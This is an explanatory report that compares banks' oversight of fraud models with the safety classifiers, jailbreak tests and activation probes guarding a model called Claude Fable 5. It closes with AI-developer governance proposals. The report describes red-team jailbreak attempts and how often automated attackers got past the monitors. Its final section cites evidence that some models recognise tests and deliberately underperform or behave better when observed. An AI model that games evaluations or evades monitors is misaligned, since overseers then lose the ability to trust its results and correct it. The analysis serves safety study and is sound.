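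The OCC said in April that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The American Bankers Association welcomed the plan, the ABA Banking Journal reported. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that examiners have begun to ask about AI during routine examinations.

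### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for all AI, including quite simple systems. The framework explicitly covers fraud detection. However, the OCC notes that the April guidance already applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic systems.

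Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even if the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Banks may have a person approve each action in advance, or watch the system and step in if needed.

The framework sets no expectations for banks and creates no enforceable standards, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But banks can learn from it what examiners may ask. Morrison Foerster says the factors for judging a system's risk include its effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the system's decisions. Banks may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance,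 and include customer compensation in their internal reports.

Bank of America's claim filter would have stood out under these factors because it led to months-long freezes that customers could hardly get reversed. But the filter was probably a set of fixed rules, so it would not be a model under the April guidance, and examiners probably would not count it as AI. They would therefore question a bank more closely for rejecting the same claims with a language model than for rejecting them with three crude flags.

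### Customers and opponents in the guidance

Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance mentions wrongly blocked customers. The 2011 definition of model risk could cover them more easily, because "adverse consequences" could include harm to customers, and a bank that froze thousands of honest people's accounts would damage its reputation. The OCC's 2021 handbook was more specific, warning that models could lead to violations of consumer protection law and that weak consumer protections could harm a bank's reputation. But the Federal Reserve removed reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, and the OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026.

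The 2026 definition covers "adverse financial consequences" without specifying whose, so it could include the losses of a benefit recipient who is evicted because a bank froze their account by mistake. But most banks will probably count only their own losses, because the regulators tie a model's importance to the bank's own business decisions and suggest measuring it by, for example, the size of a portfolio.

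The example model wrongly flags 49,950 payments a month, which costs the bank about $500,000 at $10 each. If 1% of them led to a long freeze that cost the customer $1,500, as in the Bank of America example, customers would lose about $750,000. The bank's model risk reports would then leave out more than half of the total harm.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that banks rarely price a wrong decline as carefully as a missed fraud. They propose that someone outside the fraud team approve the cost of each kind of error before a model goes live and whenever the bank retrains it. A reviewer can work out the cost that a bank has implicitly assumed by turning the first section's cost rule around. For a threshold t and a loss L,

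implied cost of a wrong block = L × t / (1 − t).

If a bank blocks $200 payments once the chance of fraud exceeds 1%, it is acting as if a wrong block cost about $2. A reviewer can ask whether the bank's staff think that figure is accurate. Aldridge and Krawciw also want reviewers to check whether wrong blocks fall more heavily on particular groups.

Other laws do protect customers. The rules on disputed transfers set deadlines for investigations, and Bank of America paid its fines for breaking consumer law, not for ignoring SR 11-7. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud.

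Similarly, the guidance does not account for opponents who adapt to a model. The 2011 text mentions changes in customer behaviour, and both versions tell banks to watch for changes in products, clients and markets. A new fraud method may well show up in that monitoring, as it did in the March example. But the regulators treat such changes as independent of the model, whereas fraudsters often change their methods because of it.

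This matters most before a bank adopts a model. In the FraudFox section's example, a validator who followed either version of the guidance and relied on past outcomes would choose the rule against night payments, although fraudsters could easily get around it. The 2011 advice to test extreme values and unusual conditions comes closest to fixing this, but the test has to include the changes a fraudster could easily make, because fraudsters don't change inputs at random.

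Of the three texts, only the 2021 statement discussed criminals who change their behaviour, and the 2026 guidance replaced it without repeating the point. A bank can still test its models against realistic opponents, and a reviewer could ask for such tests on grounds of conceptual soundness, but a bank that skips them is not departing from the guidance.

### Validation and speed

Validation is useful because developers easily overlook problems in their own work that an outsider can find with simple checks. A reviewer who compared scores with outcomes would notice that a payment with a score of 98% had only a 5% chance of being fraudulent. One who tried realistic amounts in TD's scenarios for Zelle would have seen that hardly any customer could trigger them. An error in a fraud model can also affect thousands of people before anyone complains, so it is much better to find it early.

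The main complaint is that fraudsters keep exploiting the old model's weaknesses while the bank validates its replacement. Risk.net's *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported fears that an earlier request for information about machine learning would lead to rules that stifled innovation. Those fears were about future rules, so they don't show how long validation delays a fraud model. TD's years without new scenarios don't support the complaint either, because the public record attributes them to tight budgets and old software.

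Aldridge and Krawciw instead criticize periodic validation for assuming that a model will behave the same way until the next review. A system like FraudFox, which adjusts its weights as labels arrive, may behave quite differently a year after its approval. On this view, an annual review approves a version the bank soon stops using, which is a bigger problem than delaying good models.

Whether a bank should wait for validation depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the chance that an update has a serious fault, H the harm it would do before staff noticed, g the monthly loss from keeping the old model, and t the months that validation takes. If validation always finds the fault, the bank should wait when

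q × H > g × t.

In the March example, keeping the old model costs $300,000 a month, or about $10,000 a day. Suppose the update has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would double the false-positive rate for two weeks, causing about 25,000 extra wrong blocks.

| Harm per wrong block | Expected harm without validation | Cost of waiting a month | Cost of waiting a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (declined purchase) | $12,500 | $300,000 | $10,000 |
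| $1,500 (long freeze) | $1.9 million | $300,000 | $10,000 |

If a wrong block only means a declined purchase, a month of validation costs far more than it saves, but a one-day check that would find the fault saves slightly more than it costs. If a wrong block means a frozen account, even a month of validation is justified. A bank that counts only its own $10 would make the wrong decision about freezes, so the narrower definition of model risk matters here too.

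Supporters of risk-based validation reply that banks have options between a month of review and none. The 2011 guidance already matched the depth of review to the risk. The 2021 statement let banks decide in advance which minor changes could skip a full review, and the 2026 guidance lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete. In that case, the bank should tell the people who rely on the model about its limits, and restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

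For a fraud model, a bank could validate the retraining procedure once and then run automatic tests on each weekly version. A version that passed would go live the same day. A new data source, or a switch from blocking payments to freezing accounts, would need a full review.

This approach lets small changes add up. If each weekly version may raise the false-positive rate by 2% of its previous value without a review, the rate could almost triple in a year, from 0.5% to 1.4%. The bank can prevent this by comparing each version with the last fully validated one instead of with last week's.

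### Evidence that the guidance reduced failures

Regulators have not shown how many failures the 2011 guidance prevented. The Federal Reserve attributes the 2026 revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but the revised text includes no figures on rejected models, errors found in validation, or losses avoided. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether the 2011 approach worked or what banks will lose by doing less.

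The failures at Bank of America and TD happened while the guidance was in force, but they are weak evidence against it because neither bank's main problem was a faulty statistical model. TD left most payments out of its monitoring, and Bank of America let a crude filter decide claims that the law required it to investigate. Validation might have drawn attention to both problems, but only if the banks had treated these systems as models and given the reviewers enough influence.

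The public also rarely sees validation succeed, because when a reviewer rejects a bad fraud model, the bank never uses it on customers and has no reason to announce the rejection. Banks that validate carefully may also have better staff and data, so a simple comparison with less careful banks would exaggerate the benefit of validation.

Banks supervised by the FDIC came under the guidance in 2017, six years after those supervised by the Federal Reserve and the OCC. Researchers with access to confidential records could use this gap to test the guidance's effect, comparing how often models failed in each group before and after 2017. They would have to account for differences in bank size and for FDIC banks that had already followed the guidance voluntarily. For fraud models, they would also need the number of honest customers blocked, which banks rarely publish.

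## The safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5

When a fraud model misses a fraudulent payment, the customer usually reports it to the bank within a few months. The AI company Anthropic has no comparable check on the safety classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, a language model it released on 9 June 2026. If someone evades them and gets help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the company may find out only after an attack, if at all.

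Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that protect important software. Fable 5 is open to everyone. Its classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). They also cover a few tasks in building advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips.

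### From request to fallback

The classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A document that a user uploads without reading can therefore set off an alert. The classifiers also check Fable 5's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

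A flagged request normally goes to a fallback, a less capable model that answers in Fable 5's place. In June the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The rest of the conversation stays with the fallback model unless the user switches back. Software companies that connect to Fable 5 directly have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

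For most users, this is more like having to pay with a second card than having an account frozen, because they still get an answer from a capable model. That answer helps much less if their work depends on something Fable 5 can do and Opus cannot, as may be the case in drug design.

Anthropic charges users for a request even if a classifier for biology, distillation or language-model development blocks it before Fable 5 has written anything. The company says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these classifiers have its lowest false-positive rates. The charge makes probing the system more expensive for attackers, but honest users also pay when a classifier wrongly blocks their request.

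### Training on written rules

An AI developer cannot wait for a record of completed attacks the way a bank waits for fraud reports, so Anthropic starts from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which researchers write a constitution that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of both kinds.

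The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and have a model invent attacks on the safeguards, so that the classifiers also learn from disguised requests. They add harmless material to reduce false alarms. They cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples, which avoids the label delay that banks face.

The labels, however, record only whether a text belongs to a forbidden category, not whether anyone meant or did harm. The classifier also learns any mistakes in the rules or by the model that applies them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models used to detect online abuse, describes research in which some models labelled too little content as abusive and others, trained to be cautious, labelled too much. A money-laundering model that learns from investigators' reports has a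 similar weakness.

The 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each word or part of a word, the second estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

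### Cheaper screening with probes

The successor system costs far less to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, and then added a probe, a very small classifier that reuses calculations the guarded model has already made. As a language model reads and writes, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a total T:

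T = w · a + b,

where a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. The same formula that FraudFox uses then turns T into a score between 0 and 1. The probe averages its totals over neighbouring pieces of text, so that one odd word does not set off an alert.

For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each piece of text. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. Anthropic can therefore run the probe on everything and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier:

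average cost = cost of the probe + share sent on × cost of the larger classifier.

An earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, assumed for illustration that a probe uses 0.1% as much computing as the guarded model and a large classifier uses 25%. If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, together they use about 1.5%.

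The probe sent that share of exchanges to the larger classifier in a December 2025 trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The full system flagged 0.05% of traffic, fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe had sent on. For each exchange sent on, the final score is a nearly equal mix of the probe's total and the larger classifier's. Mixing them helps because the two make different mistakes, as the quick-label and late-label fraud models did.

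Cunningham, Wei and their team paid outsiders to attack each version with eight test questions about weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
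| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last version clearly needs less computation, but there is only weak evidence that it is harder to break than the one before it. At the earlier version's rate, testers would expect to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none almost half the time by chance. The new design also explains less of the fall in refusals than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but the researchers' own version of the older design already had a rate of only 0.073%.

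These figures come from classifiers that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers extend its earlier ones and have wider coverage, so their error rates are likely to differ.

### Access, accounts and later review

Much of cybersecurity is dual use, which means that the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may send the same requests as a criminal. Whether the company agreed to the attack is usually not something a classifier can establish from the text, just as a bank cannot see what a scam victim believes. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

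| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

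The text alone is often not enough, so Anthropic also uses information about the user. It gives vetted people and organisations access to Mythos models with fewer restrictions. On Opus 5 it also considers "account trust signals", according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. These signals are the nearest equivalent to a cardholder's payment history.

Two further layers are safety training, which teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and a later review of how people have used it. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that reviewers can look for misuse that shows up only across many requests, much as a bank looks for money mules across many payments.

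### From the June launch to Fable 5.2

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct alerts as well as false positives. It cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which counts individual exchanges. If a session contained 50 requests and each had an independent 0.1% chance of an alert, about 5% of sessions would have at least one alert.

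Some of the first safeguards were hidden. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Fable 5 altered its answers to suspected distillation requests without telling the user, and Fortune (2026) covered a backlash over the quiet downgrading of requests about AI development. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their tests of the model. Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised visible fallbacks, though it expected more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Visible safeguards are also easier for attackers to probe, but they let honest users know when they are getting a weaker answer.

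On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

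Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. It still trained a stricter cyber classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

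Honest programmers therefore had more requests blocked because of a miss that, by Anthropic's account, had given attackers nothing new. A bank that adds a rule after a new kind of fraud also blocks more honest customers, but it can weigh those extra blocks against a known loss. For Fable 5, the only measure of the harm from the miss was a judgement about what other models could do, and Anthropic had an interest in finding that harm small.

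The classifiers became more permissive in biology, where they had blocked almost all requests at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now explain lab results or symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so the company did not consider it usable for professional biology research.

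Like the banks' percentage gains, the 85% is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Some of the improvement came from a classifier that better separates harmless from dangerous requests, and some from a decision to allow more, but the announcement does not show how much each contributed. The new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, according to the announcement, which gives no detection rate from before or after the change.

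Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent alerts than on Opus 5. Anthropic let everyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, but kept a wider safety margin for other cyber requests because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2 through expanded verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

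### Complaints and the safety margin

Users complained most that harmless requests set off the classifiers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the safeguards overeager, imprecise and designed mainly to avoid missing harmful requests. Anthropic largely accepts this description. It deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

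The company's main reason is that misuse in a field such as biology could be catastrophic. It also argues that a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build and would have delayed the model for users in other fields.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, for the same reason the lender in Hardt and colleagues' model raised its threshold. If a jailbreak lowers a dangerous request's score from 70 to 40 out of 100, the request gets past a threshold of 50 but not one of 20. Anthropic says many jailbreaks have only a small effect, letting through requests inside the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. The margin gives little protection against a universal jailbreak, which works on most dangerous requests in a field.

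### One true alert in a thousand

Suppose that one session in 100,000 is harmful and that a classifier has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Both the base rate and the error rates are illustrative. In 10 million sessions, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| All sessions | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

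About one in 1,000 of the classifier's alerts is correct, compared with one in seven for the less accurate fraud model in the first section. For half of the classifier's alerts to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

An alert like this can justify a fallback, which barely inconveniences an honest user, but it is far too weak to justify closing an account. A second check strengthens the evidence. If later review caught 90% of the harmful sessions among the alerts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, and its mistakes were independent of the classifier's, about one in 12 of the sessions it flagged would be harmful.

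Precision also depends on what counts as harmful. An alert on a penetration tester's request is correct under Anthropic's rules, which require the classifier to block such requests, even though the tester intends no harm. The company could therefore report that most alerts were correct even if nearly all of them were for requests from people who meant no harm.

### A loss too large for the cost rule

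If a wrong block costs a user $1 and a missed attack costs $1 billion, a classifier that follows the banks' cost rule blocks whenever the chance of harm exceeds about one in a billion.

No classifier could apply such a threshold. Anthropic would need many billions of sessions with known outcomes to check that scores of one in a billion were calibrated. The rule would also block every session. In the example above, the average session has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, which is 10,000 times the threshold. Even among the sessions that the classifier passes, about one in 10 million is harmful, which is 100 times the threshold.

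The example treats every harmful session as a $1 billion disaster, which would make the expected loss $10,000 per session and rule out offering the model. But most people who ask for dangerous help would presumably fail for other reasons. If one harmful session in a million led to a disaster, the average loss per harmful session would be $1,000 and the threshold about 0.1%. If one in a thousand did, the average loss would be $1 million and the threshold one in a million. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, so setting a threshold with this rule requires guessing how likely a harmful session is to lead to a disaster.

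Anthropic instead decides which kinds of content to block, adds a margin, and tests whether people can get through.

### Testing without outcomes

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's classifiers for a reward and found no universal jailbreak. If each hour had an independent chance p of success, the highest value of p that fits this result with 95% confidence is given by

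(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%.

This is a fairly weak guarantee. At 0.3% an hour, ten people who each worked 40 hours would have a 70% chance of success. To lower the bound to 0.03%, testers would need 10,000 hours without a success. The hours are also not fully independent, because testers learn as they go and may repeat each other's ideas.

The bound also applies only to attackers like the testers, and better attackers exist. No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that got the 2026 system, which ran two classifiers in sequence, to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the classifiers before and after the June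 change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a task and could go back whenever a classifier blocked it. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and at launch the company had seen no success on harder ones. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker claimed a jailbreak within days of the launch, but Anthropic disputed the claim. For Fable 5.1, the company reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of a scale it has proposed.

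None of these tests measures how much real misuse gets through. Unlike a bank, a developer cannot responsibly let through a random sample of the sessions it would otherwise block. It can estimate false positives by having staff read a sample of blocked sessions. Reading a random sample of the sessions that passed would be almost useless, because in the example above only one in 10 million is harmful. Reviewers would do better to read sessions that scored just below the threshold, as TD Bank should have done with its scenarios.

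Outsiders can test for false positives without Anthropic's records. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, with Opus 4.8 as a comparison, and counted how many the classifier blocked. According to the write-up, Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so a measured rate may soon be out of date. Exam questions also differ from ordinary requests, so the test is better for comparing false-positive rates across exam subjects than for estimating how many users are affected.

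### The November 2026 cyber probe

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI, another AI company, give more detailed error rates in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe for the company's model Beam that, unlike a linear probe, keeps a running memory of the conversation. They divided long work sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks.

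The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7% of harmful chunks. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, though the language models flagged fewer when they judged each session as a whole. If one session in 100,000 were harmful and the probe caught every harmful session, a false-positive rate of 0.56% would still mean that only about one alert in 560 was correct.

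The team also replayed recorded attacks that had worked against Beam. If flagged attacks count as blocked, the probe cut the average success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, a drop of 93%. The attacks covered 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The number of behaviours for which at least one attack succeeded fell less, from 77 to 16, or 79%. This number matters more than the average if an attacker can keep trying until something works.

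Real attackers might do better against the probe than the automated attacker in these recordings, which had never faced the probe and could not adapt to it. A language model labeled the chunks, and the researchers left out those on which its reasoning reached no clear verdict, so the hardest borderline cases are missing from both the training data and the test results.

### Where refused users can go

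After Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can edit it and try again, open another account or go to another provider. A new account has no record of earlier refusals, and Anthropic's trouble with users' nationality in June suggests it knows little about many of them. Verification helps the company decide whom to trust with more access but does not stop a refused user from returning under another name. Other providers have their own checks, which may be looser.

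Open-weight models are harder to control because users run them on computers they choose and can leave out any outside classifier. Their capabilities are also not far behind those of closed models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that on 3 December the best open-weight model trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6–7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Both estimates are based on test scores, which don't show when an open model could help with a particular attack. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, although attackers can rent it.

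Fable 5's classifiers therefore mainly protect abilities that weaker models lack, and only until those models catch up. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair the flaws a new model can find. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks also depends on timing, because it measures what an attacker gains over the tools available at the time. In the company's example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have counted as severe in December 2021, when nobody else could find it. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

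Honest users can also leave. A biologist whose requests Fable 5 keeps sending to a weaker model can apply for verified access, but may find it easier to download an open-weight model, where no provider reviews requests.

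## Bank-style oversight for AI developers

Most of what the public knows about Fable 5's classifiers comes from Anthropic, which decides which results to publish. A bank has less freedom, because government examiners can inspect its records and order changes. Large banks also divide risk control among several internal groups. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI developers, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House they would adopt some of them.

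### The three lines of defence

Many banks organise risk management as three lines of defence. The first line is the managers who provide a product and handle its risks. The second is specialist risk staff, who advise those managers and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both groups and reports to the board. For a fraud model, the fraud team would set the threshold and the model risk team would question it. The auditors would check that the tests had taken place and that the fraud team had acted on the results.

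The origins of the three lines of defense model are unclear, but it spread quickly after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*). In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had adopted the model, rising to 96% among financial institutions. Schuett found no public sign that big technology companies or AI labs used the model, although the big technology companies seemed to have internal auditors.

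Schuett would give first responsibility for risk at an AI company to product managers or the senior researchers who lead projects, and final responsibility to the executives in charge of research or product development. These people would look for risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, reduce them (for example, by limiting who can use a model) and report to the board. A chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. For a safety classifier, the team that runs it would measure its errors, risk staff would challenge its threshold and written rules, and auditors would check whether anyone had followed up on the attacks it missed.

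Schuett considers several objections, most of them from experience in finance. Managers often earn more by increasing profits than by reducing risk. Risk staff may be too close to those managers to oppose them, and both risk staff and auditors may lack the skills they need. Extra layers cost money and slow decisions. They can also create a false sense of security if each group assumes that another is in charge.

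Another objection is that risk staff may see only what the operating team chooses to show them. Suppose each of the three groups independently finds 80% of serious faults. Together they would miss only 0.8%. But if 10% of the faults never appear in the records that all three groups use, the groups would miss almost 11%, and having more people check those records could not bring that below 10%.

Schuett takes these weaknesses seriously but does not think they undermine the model as a whole. He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, but the survey was small and measured only perceptions. Schuett considers past scandals at companies that used the model weak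 evidence against it, because those companies may have applied it badly.

### Internal audit and the board

Schuett (2023) makes a narrower proposal in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In his sense of the term, internal auditors must be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Their job is to evaluate how the company manages risk, not to test its models, so an in-house team that attacks a model to find its weaknesses does not count as internal audit.

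Schuett expects such a team to find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. According to a New York Times report summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff at TD Bank also warned about gaps that executives left open. An internal auditor could have taken either warning to the board, though the board would still have had to act on it.

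Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as the auditors. The last problem may be worse at an AI developer than at a bank, because few auditors know how to judge a test for dangerous abilities.

### Safety buffers modelled on bank capital

Bank regulators also require banks to hold capital, the part of their funding that belongs to their owners and so absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Basel III, the international standard agreed after the financial crisis, requires more capital for riskier assets. Suppose a bank holds $100 million each of business loans, mortgages and government bonds, with risk weights of 100%, 35% and 0%. Its risk-weighted assets are $135 million, and a minimum ratio of 4.5% requires about $6.1 million of capital.

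*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a similar system for the AI models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the models on sale and subject to fewer rules. The system would not at first cover public products such as Fable 5. A riskier model would need a larger "safety buffer", made up of controls rather than money. The developer might have to isolate the model from networks, give it fewer tools, deploy it more slowly or pay for more independent audits.

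Three quantities would determine the size of the buffer. The first estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R,

where C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R its reach, each between 0 and 1. The second is the amount of expert testing:

weighted testing hours = sum of (hours × independence × access),

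where testers count for more if they are independent of the developer and can see more of the model's internal workings. The third, the alignment robustness score, also runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and uses tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure.

Mehta also proposes that the buffers grow when capabilities across the industry advance quickly, much as Basel III lets regulators demand more capital during a credit boom. A government coordinator would collect reports from developers and outside researchers and pass them to groups of specialists who can respond. It would look for shared problems, such as a type of jailbreak that works on models from more than one company. A single developer cannot see such a pattern, just as a single bank sees only part of a money-laundering route.

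### Can these quantities be measured?

Training compute is the easiest term in the first formula to measure, because a developer can count the operations. Autonomy and reach are matters of judgement. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ operations to train. An evaluator who rates its autonomy at 0.8 and its reach at 0.5 gets 4 × 10²⁵. Another evaluator with the same records, who rates them at 0.6 and 0.25, gets 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is lower by a factor of about 2.7.

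Mehta replies that risk-weighted assets are estimates too, and that banks also manipulated them by choosing favourable assumptions. Basel regulators responded with a floor. If a bank's own model gives $60 billion of risk-weighted assets and the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes creating standard tables for autonomy and reach, publishing both the developer's figure and the standard one, and penalising serious misreporting. But nobody has written those tables yet, so there is no standard figure to compare with the developer's.

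The scales also move, because Mehta defines autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry so far, and reach relative to the most widely deployed one. If a competitor released a model with twice the previous maximum reach, an unchanged model's R and compute-at-risk would both halve, although it could do as much damage as before. Mehta considers this moving scale suitable for monitoring a whole industry, but using it to set one model's controls seems a mistake, since a bank's loans do not become safer when another bank makes riskier ones.

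Testing hours are easy to count, but it is hard to decide how much weight each should get. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1.0 for testers who can examine a model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it requests, and calls these numbers placeholders. Under these weights, 1,000 hours of testing by fully independent outsiders who can only send requests would count as 200. The same hours from the developer's own staff with full access would count as 300 if their independence weight were 0.3, but only 100 if it were 0.1. Mehta gives no method for choosing that weight. He also wants to account for testers' skill, but the formula has no term for it. Nor does it consider results, so an hour counts the same whether the tester finds a serious flaw or nothing.

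The robustness score has a different weakness. Mehta cites evidence that some models recognise tests and deliberately do worse on them, and a model that recognises a test could also behave better than usual. An average score can also hide the risk from repeated attempts. If a model refused 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 400 times would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

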